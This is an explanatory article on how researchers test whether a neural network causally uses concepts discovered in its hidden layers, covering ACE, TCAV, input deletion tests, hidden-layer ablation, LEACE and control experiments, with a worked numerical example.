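# Testing whether a neural network uses the concepts discovered in it

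## What discovered concepts are and what it means for a model to use them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for the class "zebra", through a series of layers. Each hidden layer produces an *activation*, which is a vector of numbers for the input or for one part of it. The individual numbers are usually hard to interpret, so concept discovery methods search the activations for *concepts*, which are clusters, directions or subspaces that respond to a recognisable kind of input, such as stripes, car wheels or grass. Researchers look for concepts to explain why a model gave a particular output, to find shortcuts it learned from its training data, and to change its behaviour by editing the concepts.

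These purposes require that the concept affect the output, which the search does not establish. A hidden layer can contain a concept that anyone would recognise but that the later layers do not use. *Coherence* is how alike the examples of a concept look to people or to an automatic judge. A model makes *causal use* of a concept if changing the concept's value inside the model changes the output. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built tests for causal use, most of which remove or add a concept and measure the effect.

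### Finding concepts in a hidden layer

The search for concepts starts by splitting the network in two at some layer. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) writes the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h computes the activation a = h(x) and g turns a into the output. Many image networks produce a grid of activations, one for each region of the image, so the search can treat each region as a separate data point.

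One then runs many inputs through h, stacks their activations as the rows of a matrix A, and looks for a list of concept vectors V and a table of coefficients U such that A ≈ UVᵀ. The coefficients give how strongly each activation expresses each concept. Fel and colleagues pointed out that several methods with quite different histories all minimise the squared distance between A and UVᵀ, but place different constraints on U and V.

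- K-means assigns each activation to one cluster and replaces it with the centre of that cluster, so an activation can express only one concept at a time.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It can miss a dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog, because something always present hardly varies.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V, so each activation becomes a sum of parts with nothing subtracted.
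- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary, often thousands of them.

Subspace clustering expresses each activation as a combination of a few others and groups activations that appear in one another's combinations. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) uses it to find concepts that span several dimensions instead of a single direction.

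The concepts found depend on the extraction method. When Fel and colleagues repeated the extraction on different subsets of the same images, k-means and NMF returned much the same concepts each time, but PCA did not. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that training the same sparse autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed can produce very different concepts. Sparse autoencoders do seem to match human categories better than some other methods. In a comparison in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), k-means and PCA were competitive with them at reconstructing activations from few coefficients, but the k-means and PCA concepts matched hand-labelled objects in photographs less closely.

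None of these objectives includes g, the second half of the network, so every method above would return exactly the same concepts if we replaced g with a function that always outputs zero.

### How a concept gets its name

Discovery methods return vectors without names. Researchers usually name a vector by looking at the inputs that express it most strongly. Vielhaben and colleagues, for instance, sort test images by how strongly the concept appears anywhere in them and take the top few as prototypes. This is slow with thousands of concepts, so researchers now often have a vision-language model write a caption for the top images.

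Captions can predictably name an animal when the feature responds to the background. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, describe an SAE feature that responds to tangled branches. The captioning model called it "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" because the top images for the feature also contained birds. They examined 300 features in each of two models and found this kind of error in 125 of the 300 when the captioning model was shown whole images overlaid with a heatmap. Hiding the inactive parts of each image reduced the count to 23 in one model and 19 in the other. These were the 300 features on which two naming methods disagreed most, so the rate among ordinary features is presumably lower.

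Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested how well a feature's text description predicts which images activate it. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that also reads images, the description and two similar-looking images, and had it pick the image that activated the feature more. It was right 59% to 74% of the time, depending on the dataset and the vision model, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose a little when the model saw the images that activated the feature most instead of the description, and reached 68% to 77% when it also saw images with low activation.

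A name is a guess about what a concept responds to, and often a loose one. Even a perfect name would describe only when the concept is active, which is a fact about h. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues similarly that top-activating examples in general give a correlational account of a component, not a causal one.

### The ACE pipeline and the TCAV score

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) describe ACE, a pipeline that both discovers concepts and ranks them. They ran it on Inception-V3, an image classifier, separately for each of 100 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

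1. Segment. Take 50 images of the class and cut each one into patches of similar pixels at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments), so as to catch textures, parts and whole objects. This yields about 7,250 segments.
2. Embed. Resize every segment to the classifier's input size, run it through the network on its own, and record the activation at a late hidden layer.
3. Cluster. Run k-means with 25 clusters, keep the 40 segments nearest each centre, and throw out clusters that are very small or that come from only a few images. Each cluster that remains is a concept.
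4. Rank. Give every concept an importance score, and show the user the highest-scoring ones.

The score in the last step is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, had devised for concepts that a person defines by supplying examples. First one trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the concept's examples from those of random images. The vector v perpendicular to the boundary, on the concept's side, is the concept activation vector. Then, for each input x of class k, one computes a sensitivity

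S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v,

where gₖ is the model's score for class k. S(x) is the rate at which that score rises as the activation moves a tiny step in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's inputs for which the sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = (number of class-k inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k inputs).

If v stands for stripes and k for zebras, a score of 1 means a small step towards stripes raises the model's zebra output on every zebra picture. Any set of images, even a random one, produces some vector v. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain v many times, typically 500, against fresh random images, and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5.

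Unlike the clustering, TCAV involves g. *ICON decomposition* (2026) explains that such scores were meant to show that the output is sensitive to a concept, not just that the layer contains it. The paper also reports that, in practice, small changes to the example images can shift the scores a good deal, and that a concept's score includes the contributions of other concepts it tends to occur with.

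In ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues define an important concept as one whose presence is *necessary* for the correct prediction, but they score concepts with TCAV, which measures whether a very small push in one direction helps. A concept can pass that test on every image and still be unnecessary. As a separate check, they also deleted concepts from images and pasted them onto blank ones.

### What people can judge and what they cannot

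People find ACE's concepts coherent and meaningful. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants sets of six images, five from one concept and one from elsewhere, and asked them to find the odd one out. On average, participants answered 14.9 of 15 questions correctly for discovered concepts and 14.6 of 15 for hand-labelled concepts. In a second test, participants saw four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the concept's segments as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. When asked to describe the concept in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym of it.

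Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, ran a similar test on text, with 56 features of sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model. The human judges, Paulo and Belrose themselves, had to pick the odd one out of five passages. They scored 65%, clearly above the 20% expected from guessing. This is well below ACE's figure, but the two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

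Such results give no evidence about whether the model uses the concepts. The participants saw segments that came from clustering the activations of h. They never saw the model's outputs, and the outputs could not have changed their answers. If g were replaced by a constant, all 30 people would still have found the odd image out. Training shaped h and g together, so a late layer probably holds mostly things that g needs. That is a fair reason to expect some connection between the concepts and the output, but the coherence score adds nothing to it.

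ACE's own results show that you can't tell from how well a concept's segments match whether the concept is important to a class. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so Ghorbani and colleagues expected its segments to form a coherent cluster, but they found that the lettering was important to the police van class and the asphalt was not. In the basketball class, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected.

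### A small numerical example

Three numbers are enough to show the gap. Take a layer whose activations have three coordinates, followed by a g that just multiplies them by the weights w = (2, 1, 0) and adds up. Suppose that some method has found these concepts, each of length 1:

c1 = (1, 0, 0), c2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0), c3 = (0, 0, 1).

Call c3 "grass". Now an input arrives with the activation

a = 2c1 + 1c2 + 5c3 = (2.6, 0.8, 5).

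The output is 2 × 2.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 5 = 6.

| Concept | Amount in the activation | Output per unit (w · c) | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| c2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| c3 ("grass") | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Grass is by far the most strongly expressed concept, but it contributes nothing to the output. The input would rank high among grass's top-activating images, people would agree on the concept's name, and a reconstruction without grass would be terrible. Vielhaben and colleagues make the same distinction between expression and relevance for real classifiers whose last step is linear. They measure how strongly the input expresses a concept by the length of the concept's part of the activation, and its relevance to the class by the product of that part with the weights.

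In this example, g is linear, so its gradient is w for every input. The sensitivities are therefore the numbers in the third column, and the TCAV scores are 1, 1 and 0. The scores depend only on the signs of the sensitivities, so although they look right here, c1 would still score 1 with weights of (0.001, 1, 0), when it would hardly affect the output. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a score of 0 doesn't show that a concept is unused, since a concept that lowers the output on every input also scores 0.

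Estimation error makes this worse, because in practice v is estimated from a limited set of images. If the vector for grass comes out as (0.01, 0, 1), its sensitivity is 0.02 and its score jumps from 0 to 1. If it comes out as (−0.01, 0, 1), the score is 0 again. Schnoor and colleagues show that more example images do not fix this. The vector becomes more stable, but the sensitivity to a concept with no real influence is still equally likely to be positive or negative. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. Kim and colleagues' repeated retraining also offers some protection, since the scores for grass would fall on both sides of 0.5.

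### Readable, used, sufficient

People mean quite different things when they say that a model "represents" or "encodes" a concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Even the definition of "represent" is disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by the philosopher Harding that an activation represents a property only if the system uses the information to do its task. It is clearer to drop the word and make one of the following claims.

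**The concept can be read from the layer.** This can be tested by observation alone. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. In the example, a probe would recover the amount of grass perfectly from the third coordinate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives one reason a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the concept, which is that the information may be left over from earlier processing and later layers may never access it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a 2021 test in which Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had found and observed the effect on the model's behaviour. They found that how well a property could be probed did not necessarily reflect how much it mattered to the task.

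How well a probe can read a concept from a model's activations doesn't reliably show whether the model uses the concept there. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model to count objects. In its final layers, a probe could read the total count from the activations at a single object with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations with ones from a picture with a different count did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but the same replacement changed the prediction from 1 to 2.

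**The output depends on the concept.** Testing this requires an intervention, in which we change the concept's value, leave the rest of the activation as it was, run g again and compare the outputs. Correlation is not enough, because an earlier layer might drive both the concept and the output, as Joshi and colleagues explain. When g is linear, we can calculate the result of any intervention from the weights, as in the table. TCAV's gradient also lets us calculate the result without running g again, but only for very small changes.

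Ablating part of a model can show its causal relevance (changing the part changes the behaviour) but not its causal role (what the part does), a distinction drawn by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. If removing a concept changes nothing, it is safer to conclude that removing it at that point had no effect than that the model does not use it. Later components can partly compensate for the removal, and the result can depend on where one intervenes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to match brackets and could read the nesting depth from a hidden layer. Removing the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy on their harder tasks. But when they intervened inside the attention mechanism, which finds the matching bracket, they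 found that the same directions contributed to that process.

**A set of concepts is enough for the output.** Testing this also requires an intervention, in which one removes everything outside the set and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In the example, {c1, c2} is sufficient because the output stays at 6 without grass. A weaker claim, that one can *predict* the output from the concepts' values, needs only observation and is easily mistaken for the stronger one. If all the pictures of one class have grass in them, grass will predict that class even if g gives it no weight.

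A concept can be sufficient for a model's answer without being necessary for it. Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever the output is above 1.5. The output is 4 when only c1 is kept and 2 when only c2 is kept, so either concept is sufficient for a "yes". Neither is necessary, because if either one is removed, the other still produces a "yes". A researcher who removed one concept at a time would find that the answer never changed, and might conclude that the model used none of them.

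## Deleting and pasting concepts in the input

The simplest place to remove a concept is the input. Researchers cover the part of the image that shows the concept, run the edited image through the whole network, and check whether the prediction changes. Ghorbani and colleagues used such edits to check the importance ranking that ACE produced with TCAV.

### Adding and removing concepts in ranked order

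Two tests for concepts were adapted from tests that Dabkowski and Gal devised in 2017 for explanations made of pixels. *Smallest sufficient concepts* (SSC) starts with an empty image and adds concepts until the model predicts the right class. *Smallest destroying concepts* (SDC) starts with the full image and removes concepts until the prediction is wrong.

Both tests need a rule for which pixels belong to which concept. For a new image, the procedure goes like this:

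1. Segment the image at the same three resolutions as in the discovery stage.
2. Run each segment through the network on its own and assign it to the concept whose examples have the closest activations.
3. Take the concepts of the image's class in order of their TCAV scores.
4. For SDC, paint the top concept's segments a flat grey and classify the image, then paint over the second concept as well, and so on. For SSC, start from a grey image and restore the segments in the same order.

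Ghorbani and colleagues did this with Inception-V3 on 1,000 ImageNet validation images from their 100 classes. When they restored only the five most important concepts, accuracy reached about 80% of its original level. When they removed those five instead, the model misclassified more than 80% of the images it had got right.

Painting over enough of any image will make a classifier fail, so these numbers need a baseline. The same plots include curves for concepts in random order and in reverse order of importance. If the ranking is informative, accuracy should change more slowly in both than when the most important concepts come first. Ghorbani and colleagues presented the experiment as confirming the TCAV scores, but the comparison controls only for the number of concepts, not the number of pixels. If highly ranked concepts tend to be large pieces of the object, accuracy would change faster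 with the ranking than with a random order even if it depended only on how much of the object remained visible.

The assignment of segments to concepts is also rough. Segments at different resolutions overlap, so each pixel belongs to three segments, which may be assigned to three different concepts. Painting over one concept can therefore remove part of another. Every segment goes to its nearest concept, even if it doesn't closely resemble any. ACE also sometimes splits what people would call one concept. It found wavy, calm and shiny ocean as separate concepts with similarly high scores, so removing the wavy ocean from a picture may leave much of the ocean in place.

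The tests follow a fixed ranking of concepts, so despite their names they don't search for the smallest possible set. Such a search is possible if one erases concepts in a hidden layer instead of in the image. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for sufficient and destroying sets from which no concept can be dropped. They report that a single image can have hundreds or thousands of these sets, so a ranking probably finds only one of many.

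The headline figures cover only the concepts that TCAV ranked highest, which is their main limitation as evidence of how often coherent concepts matter. They would look much the same whether the remaining concepts of each class had modest effects or none. The reversed order starts with the low-ranked concepts, but it gives the accuracy as more of them are removed, not the effect of each one. Ghorbani and colleagues mention that the few incoherent concepts ACE returned were never among a class's top five. That suggests incoherent concepts tend to get low scores, but it doesn't show how many coherent ones do too.

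### Pasting patches onto a blank image

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether a classifier needs the parts of an object to be in the right places. For each class, they made 100 "stitched" images by pasting patches of the class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. Inception-V3 classified more than 80% of the stitched images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

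This is quite strong evidence that, for some classes, a few patches are enough in no particular arrangement. Patches of basketball jersey, zebra skin and king snake pattern were each enough. The result also fits earlier findings that image classifiers rely heavily on texture and can do well with small local features. For the classes with poor results, the test can't show whether the arrangement matters or four concepts are too few.

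Stitching four *low-ranked* concepts from the same class would have been a useful control, because almost any piece of a zebra might be enough for the network to predict "zebra". A single patch of skin contains stripes, two colours, fur and perhaps the edge of a leg. Without this control, we can't tell whether the ranking identified the most important concepts, only that the patches contain enough for the prediction.

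### Concept flipping with inpainting

Vielhaben and colleagues used the SDC test to compare discovery methods, in an experiment they call concept flipping. They filled the removed regions with an inpainting algorithm, which continues the surrounding picture into the hole, because grey patches produce images unlike anything in the training data. They left out the SSC test because it begins with most of the image missing, and filling in that much realistically would take a much better algorithm.

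They also plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues had plotted it against the number of concepts. Counting concepts favors methods with bigger patches, because each step hides more of the image.

Vielhaben and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes, including golden retriever, zebra and police van, and concepts from the last hidden layer of a ResNet50 classifier. For the MCD variants, they assigned each location in the image to the concept most active there, or to a remainder for everything the concepts didn't cover. They then removed the concepts in order of relevance to that image, leaving the remainder in place. ACE has no scores for individual images, so they had to remove its concepts in the order of the class-wide TCAV scores, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

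The method whose curve falls fastest is not necessarily the best, because a method could return a single concept that covers the whole object. Removing that concept would leave only background, so accuracy would collapse at the first step, but the user would learn only where the object is, which an ordinary heatmap already shows.

Two of the methods came close to doing this. PCA and one variant of MCD force their concepts to be perpendicular to each other, and with both, accuracy dropped after the first concept and then stayed flat. On a picture of a golden retriever, neither separated the head from the fur, probably because activations for different parts of a dog are similar. Once the first concept captures what they share, a perpendicular second concept has little left to describe.

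The flat stretches are only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the later concepts. Those concepts were barely active in the images to begin with, and earlier deletions had already removed the dog.

Among the methods without the perpendicular constraint, MCD's subspace clustering produced the steepest fall, ahead of k-means and ACE. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that MCD's concepts are the most faithful to the model. This conclusion depends partly on looking at the concepts, because the curve alone can't distinguish a good set of concepts from one big patch.

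### Masking instead of filling

Inpainting may restore some of the information that the removal was supposed to take away. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, leave the hole unfilled. Their method, HU-MCD, builds its concepts from segments made by the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts. To hide a region, HU-MCD passes a mask through the network being explained, together with the image, and at each layer discards the values that depend only on hidden pixels. This is roughly like running the network on an irregularly shaped image.

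Masking is hardest near the edges, where a convolutional layer combines visible and hidden pixels. Discarding all the mixed values shrinks the visible region at every layer, but keeping them lets hidden content leak in. An existing remedy pads the edge with averages of the neighbouring visible pixels, which can turn a neatly cut-out car tyre into a uniform blob. As a compromise, Grobrügge and colleagues let the first layer see a narrow band around the segment and apply the mask only after that layer. They also shrink any segment that covers more than a quarter of the image, so that a large piece of background doesn't reveal the object's outline.

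The shape of a deleted region gives information about the class, as when the hole is shaped like an aeroplane. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits this finding to ROAD, a benchmark for pixel explanations.

Grobrügge and colleagues ran both deletion and insertion on 500 images from the same ten classes. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD on deletion. On insertion its lead over MCD narrowed, and ACE did little better than a random order.

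The comparison has a serious confound. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that ACE deletes with grey, MCD with inpainting and HU-MCD with masking, so the curves reflect both the quality of the concepts and the way they are removed. In the supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, the same method gave worse curves when grey replaced the masking, whether the segments stayed at their original size or were cropped and enlarged as in ACE. The paper reasonably takes this as evidence in favour of masking, but some of HU-MCD's lead may then come from the masking rather than from its concepts.

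Grobrügge and colleagues also asked 41 people to match a highlighted image region to one of five concepts. Accuracy was 70% for HU-MCD, 43% for ACE and 31% for MCD; guessing would give 20%. People found ACE's concepts easier to tell apart than MCD's, but MCD did better on the insertion test, so the human ranking of these two methods disagrees with their ranking by effect on the model. I would not put much weight on this reversal, given the confound.

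### Removing a named concept with an image editor

Image generators can make more natural edits. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-Image-1, an image-editing model, written instructions to remove a named concept from a photograph and change as little else as possible. They used four classifiers and 41 concepts, each paired with an ImageNet class. People had chosen these concepts in advance, so the test doesn't cover concepts discovered in a network.

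For each edit, they measured how far the class probability and the concept's importance score fell. The score came from Visual-TCAV, a variant of TCAV that estimates the size of a concept's contribution as well as its direction. The two drops tended to go together, with a rank correlation of 0.656, where 1 would mean that both ranked the edits identically. Some of this agreement may be built in, because the score depends on the gradients of the same class output that the edit lowers.

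Most changes in importance were close to zero, with an average of 0.031. The pairs include asparagus with stone walls and tattoos with zebras, where there was often presumably nothing to remove, so these results don't estimate how often coherent concepts go unused. Other pairs have the opposite problem. One edit removed "sphere" from pictures of golf balls, and it is hard to see how that could leave a golf ball.

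### What an input edit changes inside the model

Editing an image changes a concept in a hidden layer only indirectly, by changing pixels. Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests as a measure of faithfulness, partly because they think nobody knows how to delete one concept from an image without affecting others, and partly because edited images can be off-distribution. *What is Missing?* (2026) adds that whatever fills the deleted region may introduce new concepts.

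The earlier numerical example shows how both problems can mislead. The activation was 2c1 + 1c2 + 5c3, where c3 is grass, and the output of 6 came only from c1 and c2, at 2 per unit. Suppose the patch of grass also contains an animal's hooves, which express c1, and painting over the patch leaves 1c1 + 1c2. The output falls to 4, so grass looks important although g gives it no weight. If the fill also happens to express one unit of c2, the activation becomes 1c1 + 2c2 and the output is 6 again, so the hooves look irrelevant too.

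One can guard against this by measuring the concepts' values before and after the edit. Two recent methods measure how a concept's score responds to changes in the image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) deletes the region associated with a concept and records how much that concept's score changes. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) masks regions, such as the optic disc in a picture of the eye, in many combinations and marks a concept as suspect if its score responds strongly to irrelevant regions. Neither method tests how the concept affects the output, so that needs a separate test.

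Random deletions help with a different problem, the damage that any edit does. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* regenerates the input without the concept and compares the result with the same number of random deletions. For image patches, one would want to match the area as well.

Input edits have an advantage over edits to a hidden layer because the network computes the new activation itself. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses the activation for a matched image without a visual cue as the target for an edit inside the model.

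When the concept's value is measured, an unchanged prediction is easier to interpret than a changed one. Suppose an edit removes the asphalt from a picture and the asphalt concept's value drops to nearly zero. If the model still predicts "police van", it did not need the concept to make that prediction for that picture, unless the fill happened to compensate. If the prediction changes, the cause could be the loss of the asphalt, the tyres, the shadow under the van or anything else that was in the patch.

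## Removing a concept from a hidden layer

A researcher can also edit the activation instead of the image. The network computes a = h(x), the researcher removes the concept from a to get a new activation a′, and g turns a′ into an output. This way, nothing else in the image has to be removed with the concept, whereas removing the grass also removed the hooves. However, there are several ways to remove a concept from a vector, and they can give very different results.

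### What to subtract

Suppose the discovery method has written the activation as

a = u₁c₁ + u₂c₂ + … + e,

where each u is the amount of a concept and e is the part that the concepts fail to reconstruct. The simplest removal sets one amount to zero:

a′ = a − uⱼcⱼ.

In the running example, a = 2c1 + 1c2 + 5c3 = (2.6, 0.8, 5), and g multiplies the entries of a by the weights (2, 1, 0) and adds the results. Setting the amount of c1 to zero changes a to (0.6, 0.8, 5) and lowers the output from 6 to 2.

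Alternatively, one can *project out* the concept's direction. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

a′ = a − (a · v)v.

For a concept that spans several dimensions, projecting it out gives a′ = a − BBᵀa, where the columns of the matrix B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept. Projecting out c1 gives (0, 0.8, 5) and an output of 0.8. The extra drop of 1.2 comes from c2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which lies partly along c1. Removing c3 doesn't change the output under either method.

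Zeroing a concept's amount removes only the share of the activation that the decomposition assigned to that concept, and another decomposition might assign a different share. Projection removes everything along the concept's direction, whichever concept it came from. It doesn't depend on the other concepts in the list, so it also works when only a direction is available, such as a concept activation vector. The two methods give the same result when the concept is perpendicular to everything else in the sum.

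A third option is to replace the amount with some other value t:

a′ = a + (t − uⱼ)cⱼ.

Here t can be the concept's average amount over many inputs or its amount in one other input. If the average image has 1.5 units of c1 and another image has 3, the output becomes 5 when t is the average and 8 when t is the other image's amount. Using the average tests whether the difference between this input's amount of the concept and the typical amount affects the output, so a concept that is equally strong in every input will seem to have no effect, however heavily g weights it. Using another input's amount tests whether the output changes with the concept.

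One can edit g instead of a, by setting the weights tied to the concept to zero. This tests how the network performs without those connections. In the example, c1 lies along the first coordinate, so zeroing the first weight gives 0.8, the same as projection.

### Erasing a labelled concept with LEACE

Sometimes one knows a concept through labels, such as whether each image contains grass, and not through a vector. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the smallest edit to the activations after which no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this condition holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the label. The edit is

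a′ = a − W⁺PW(a − μ),

where μ is the mean activation and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions ("whitening"). P then projects onto the directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

For a label with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction in the rescaled space, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. If the activations have an invertible covariance matrix Σ, and δ is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, the formula simplifies to

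a′ = a − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

LEACE subtracts a multiple of δ from each activation, but it determines how much to subtract by measuring the activation along a different direction, Σ⁻¹δ. If the activations are already centred and whitened, the two directions are the same and LEACE becomes an orthogonal projection. *MidSteer* (2026) also derives this special case.

For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Images with and without grass differ, on average, only in the first number. Projecting out δ makes the first number the same for every image. LEACE instead sets it to its mean plus half of the second number's deviation from its own mean. The first number therefore keeps the part that could be predicted from the second, which has the same average with and without grass.

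If LEACE changes the output, the later layers probably relied on information about the concept that a linear classifier could read. If it doesn't, they may still use the concept in a nonlinear form, because LEACE leaves such information in place. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can remove all nonlinear traces without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. A change in the output can also mislead. If most pictures with grass are of zebras, erasing grass also erases some information about zebras. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a variant called SPLINCE addresses this by preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label.

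The table compares the removals, with the output for c1 in the running example.

| Removal | What it tests | Output (6 before removal) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the amount to zero | The share this decomposition gives the concept | 2 |
| Project out the direction | Everything along the direction | 0.8 |
| Replace by the average (1.5) | This input's difference from a typical one | 5 |
| Replace by another input's value (3) | Whether the output follows the concept's value | 8 |
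| Erase with LEACE | Linearly readable information about a label | Depends on the other activations |
| Zero the weights | The connections tied to the concept | 0.8 |

### Choosing the replacement value

Zero seems like the natural value for a missing concept, but the later layers may treat it as information. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied language models that judge whether a statement is true or false. They compare each statement with a matching one of the opposite kind and describe any replacement value v as a dose,

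λ = (v − m) / (a − m),

where a is the neuron's normal value and m is the midpoint between its values for the two statements. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 makes it neutral, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron is at 3 for a true statement and at 1 for the matching false one. Setting it to zero is then a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than an actual false statement would. The dose also differs from one pair of statements to the next, so an average over many zero ablations mixes edits of very different strengths.

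Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can damage a model's performance. *Deletion* removes information about the input, and only this kind of damage measures what the component contributed. *Spoofing* adds false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that never arose in training.

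To reduce spoofing, *optimal ablation* uses the replacement constant that harms the model's predictions least. It removes as much information about the individual input as zero ablation does, because a constant is the same for every input. If another input-independent replacement does more damage, the extra damage must therefore come from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using sentences that it must complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as replacing the component's value with its mean, and 18% as much as replacing it with the value from another random input. The choice of method also affects which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components by importance with the ranking from *counterfactual*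 replacement, which takes the value from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

Optimal ablation, like mean ablation, replaces a component's output with a constant, which can preserve information common to all the test inputs, such as the fact that the next word is a name. Both methods can therefore underestimate the importance of a component that does the same job on every input.

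These results are for attention heads and layers. Setting a discovered concept to zero is probably less disruptive in some cases, such as for an SAE feature, which is already zero on most inputs. But zero is outside the normal range for a direction along which all activations lie between 5 and 7.

### Measuring the change in the output

The most direct measure of the effect of removing a concept is the change in a class's *logit*, its score before the network turns scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the average logit before comparing.

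Removing a concept can change a logit a lot without changing the prediction. In the example, zeroing c1 lowers the output from 6 to 2. Suppose this output is the logit for "zebra" and there is only one rival class. The prediction flips if the rival's logit is 3, but not if it is 1. The share of predictions that flip therefore depends on how close the logits were before the removal, as well as on the concept.

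Accuracy can understate how many predictions an edit changes, because inputs that go from wrong to right cancel out those that go from right to wrong. Li and Janson avoid this by comparing the edited model's predictions with the original model's instead of with the correct labels.

One can also compare all the class probabilities at once. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ),

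where p holds the probabilities before the removal and q those after it. With the rival at 1, the probability of "zebra" goes from 0.993 to 0.731, and the divergence is about 0.28, although the prediction is the same. The divergence registers any change in the probabilities, including changes among classes that nobody was asking about.

### Two controls

Any edit does some damage, so researchers usually repeat the removal with the same number of random directions. *LEACE* reports a test that erased the part of speech of each word from every layer of LLaMA-30B, a language model from 2023. The model's prediction error rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left the error at 0.62.

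Results for an older erasure method, INLP, show why this control matters. INLP repeatedly trains a classifier and projects out the directions that classifier used. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) used INLP to remove grammatical dependencies from BERT, which took 779 projections. BERT's word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 9%, but the same number of random projections alone reduced it to 5%.

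This control is fairly easy to pass, because removing a concept normally changes the activation more than removing a random direction does. In an activation of 2,048 numbers, a random direction accounts for about 0.05% of the squared length on average. Concept directions usually account for much more, because discovery methods select directions along which the activations are large or vary a lot. A stricter control would match the size of the edit as well as the number of directions removed.

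The other control concerns the reconstruction error e. Some removals rebuild the activation from its concepts and leave one out, so e disappears too. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, therefore take the full reconstruction as the baseline. If z holds the feature values and D is the decoder that turns them back into an activation, the effect of feature j is

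g(D(z − zⱼeⱼ)) − g(D(z)),

where eⱼ is a vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, so the two terms differ only in that feature.

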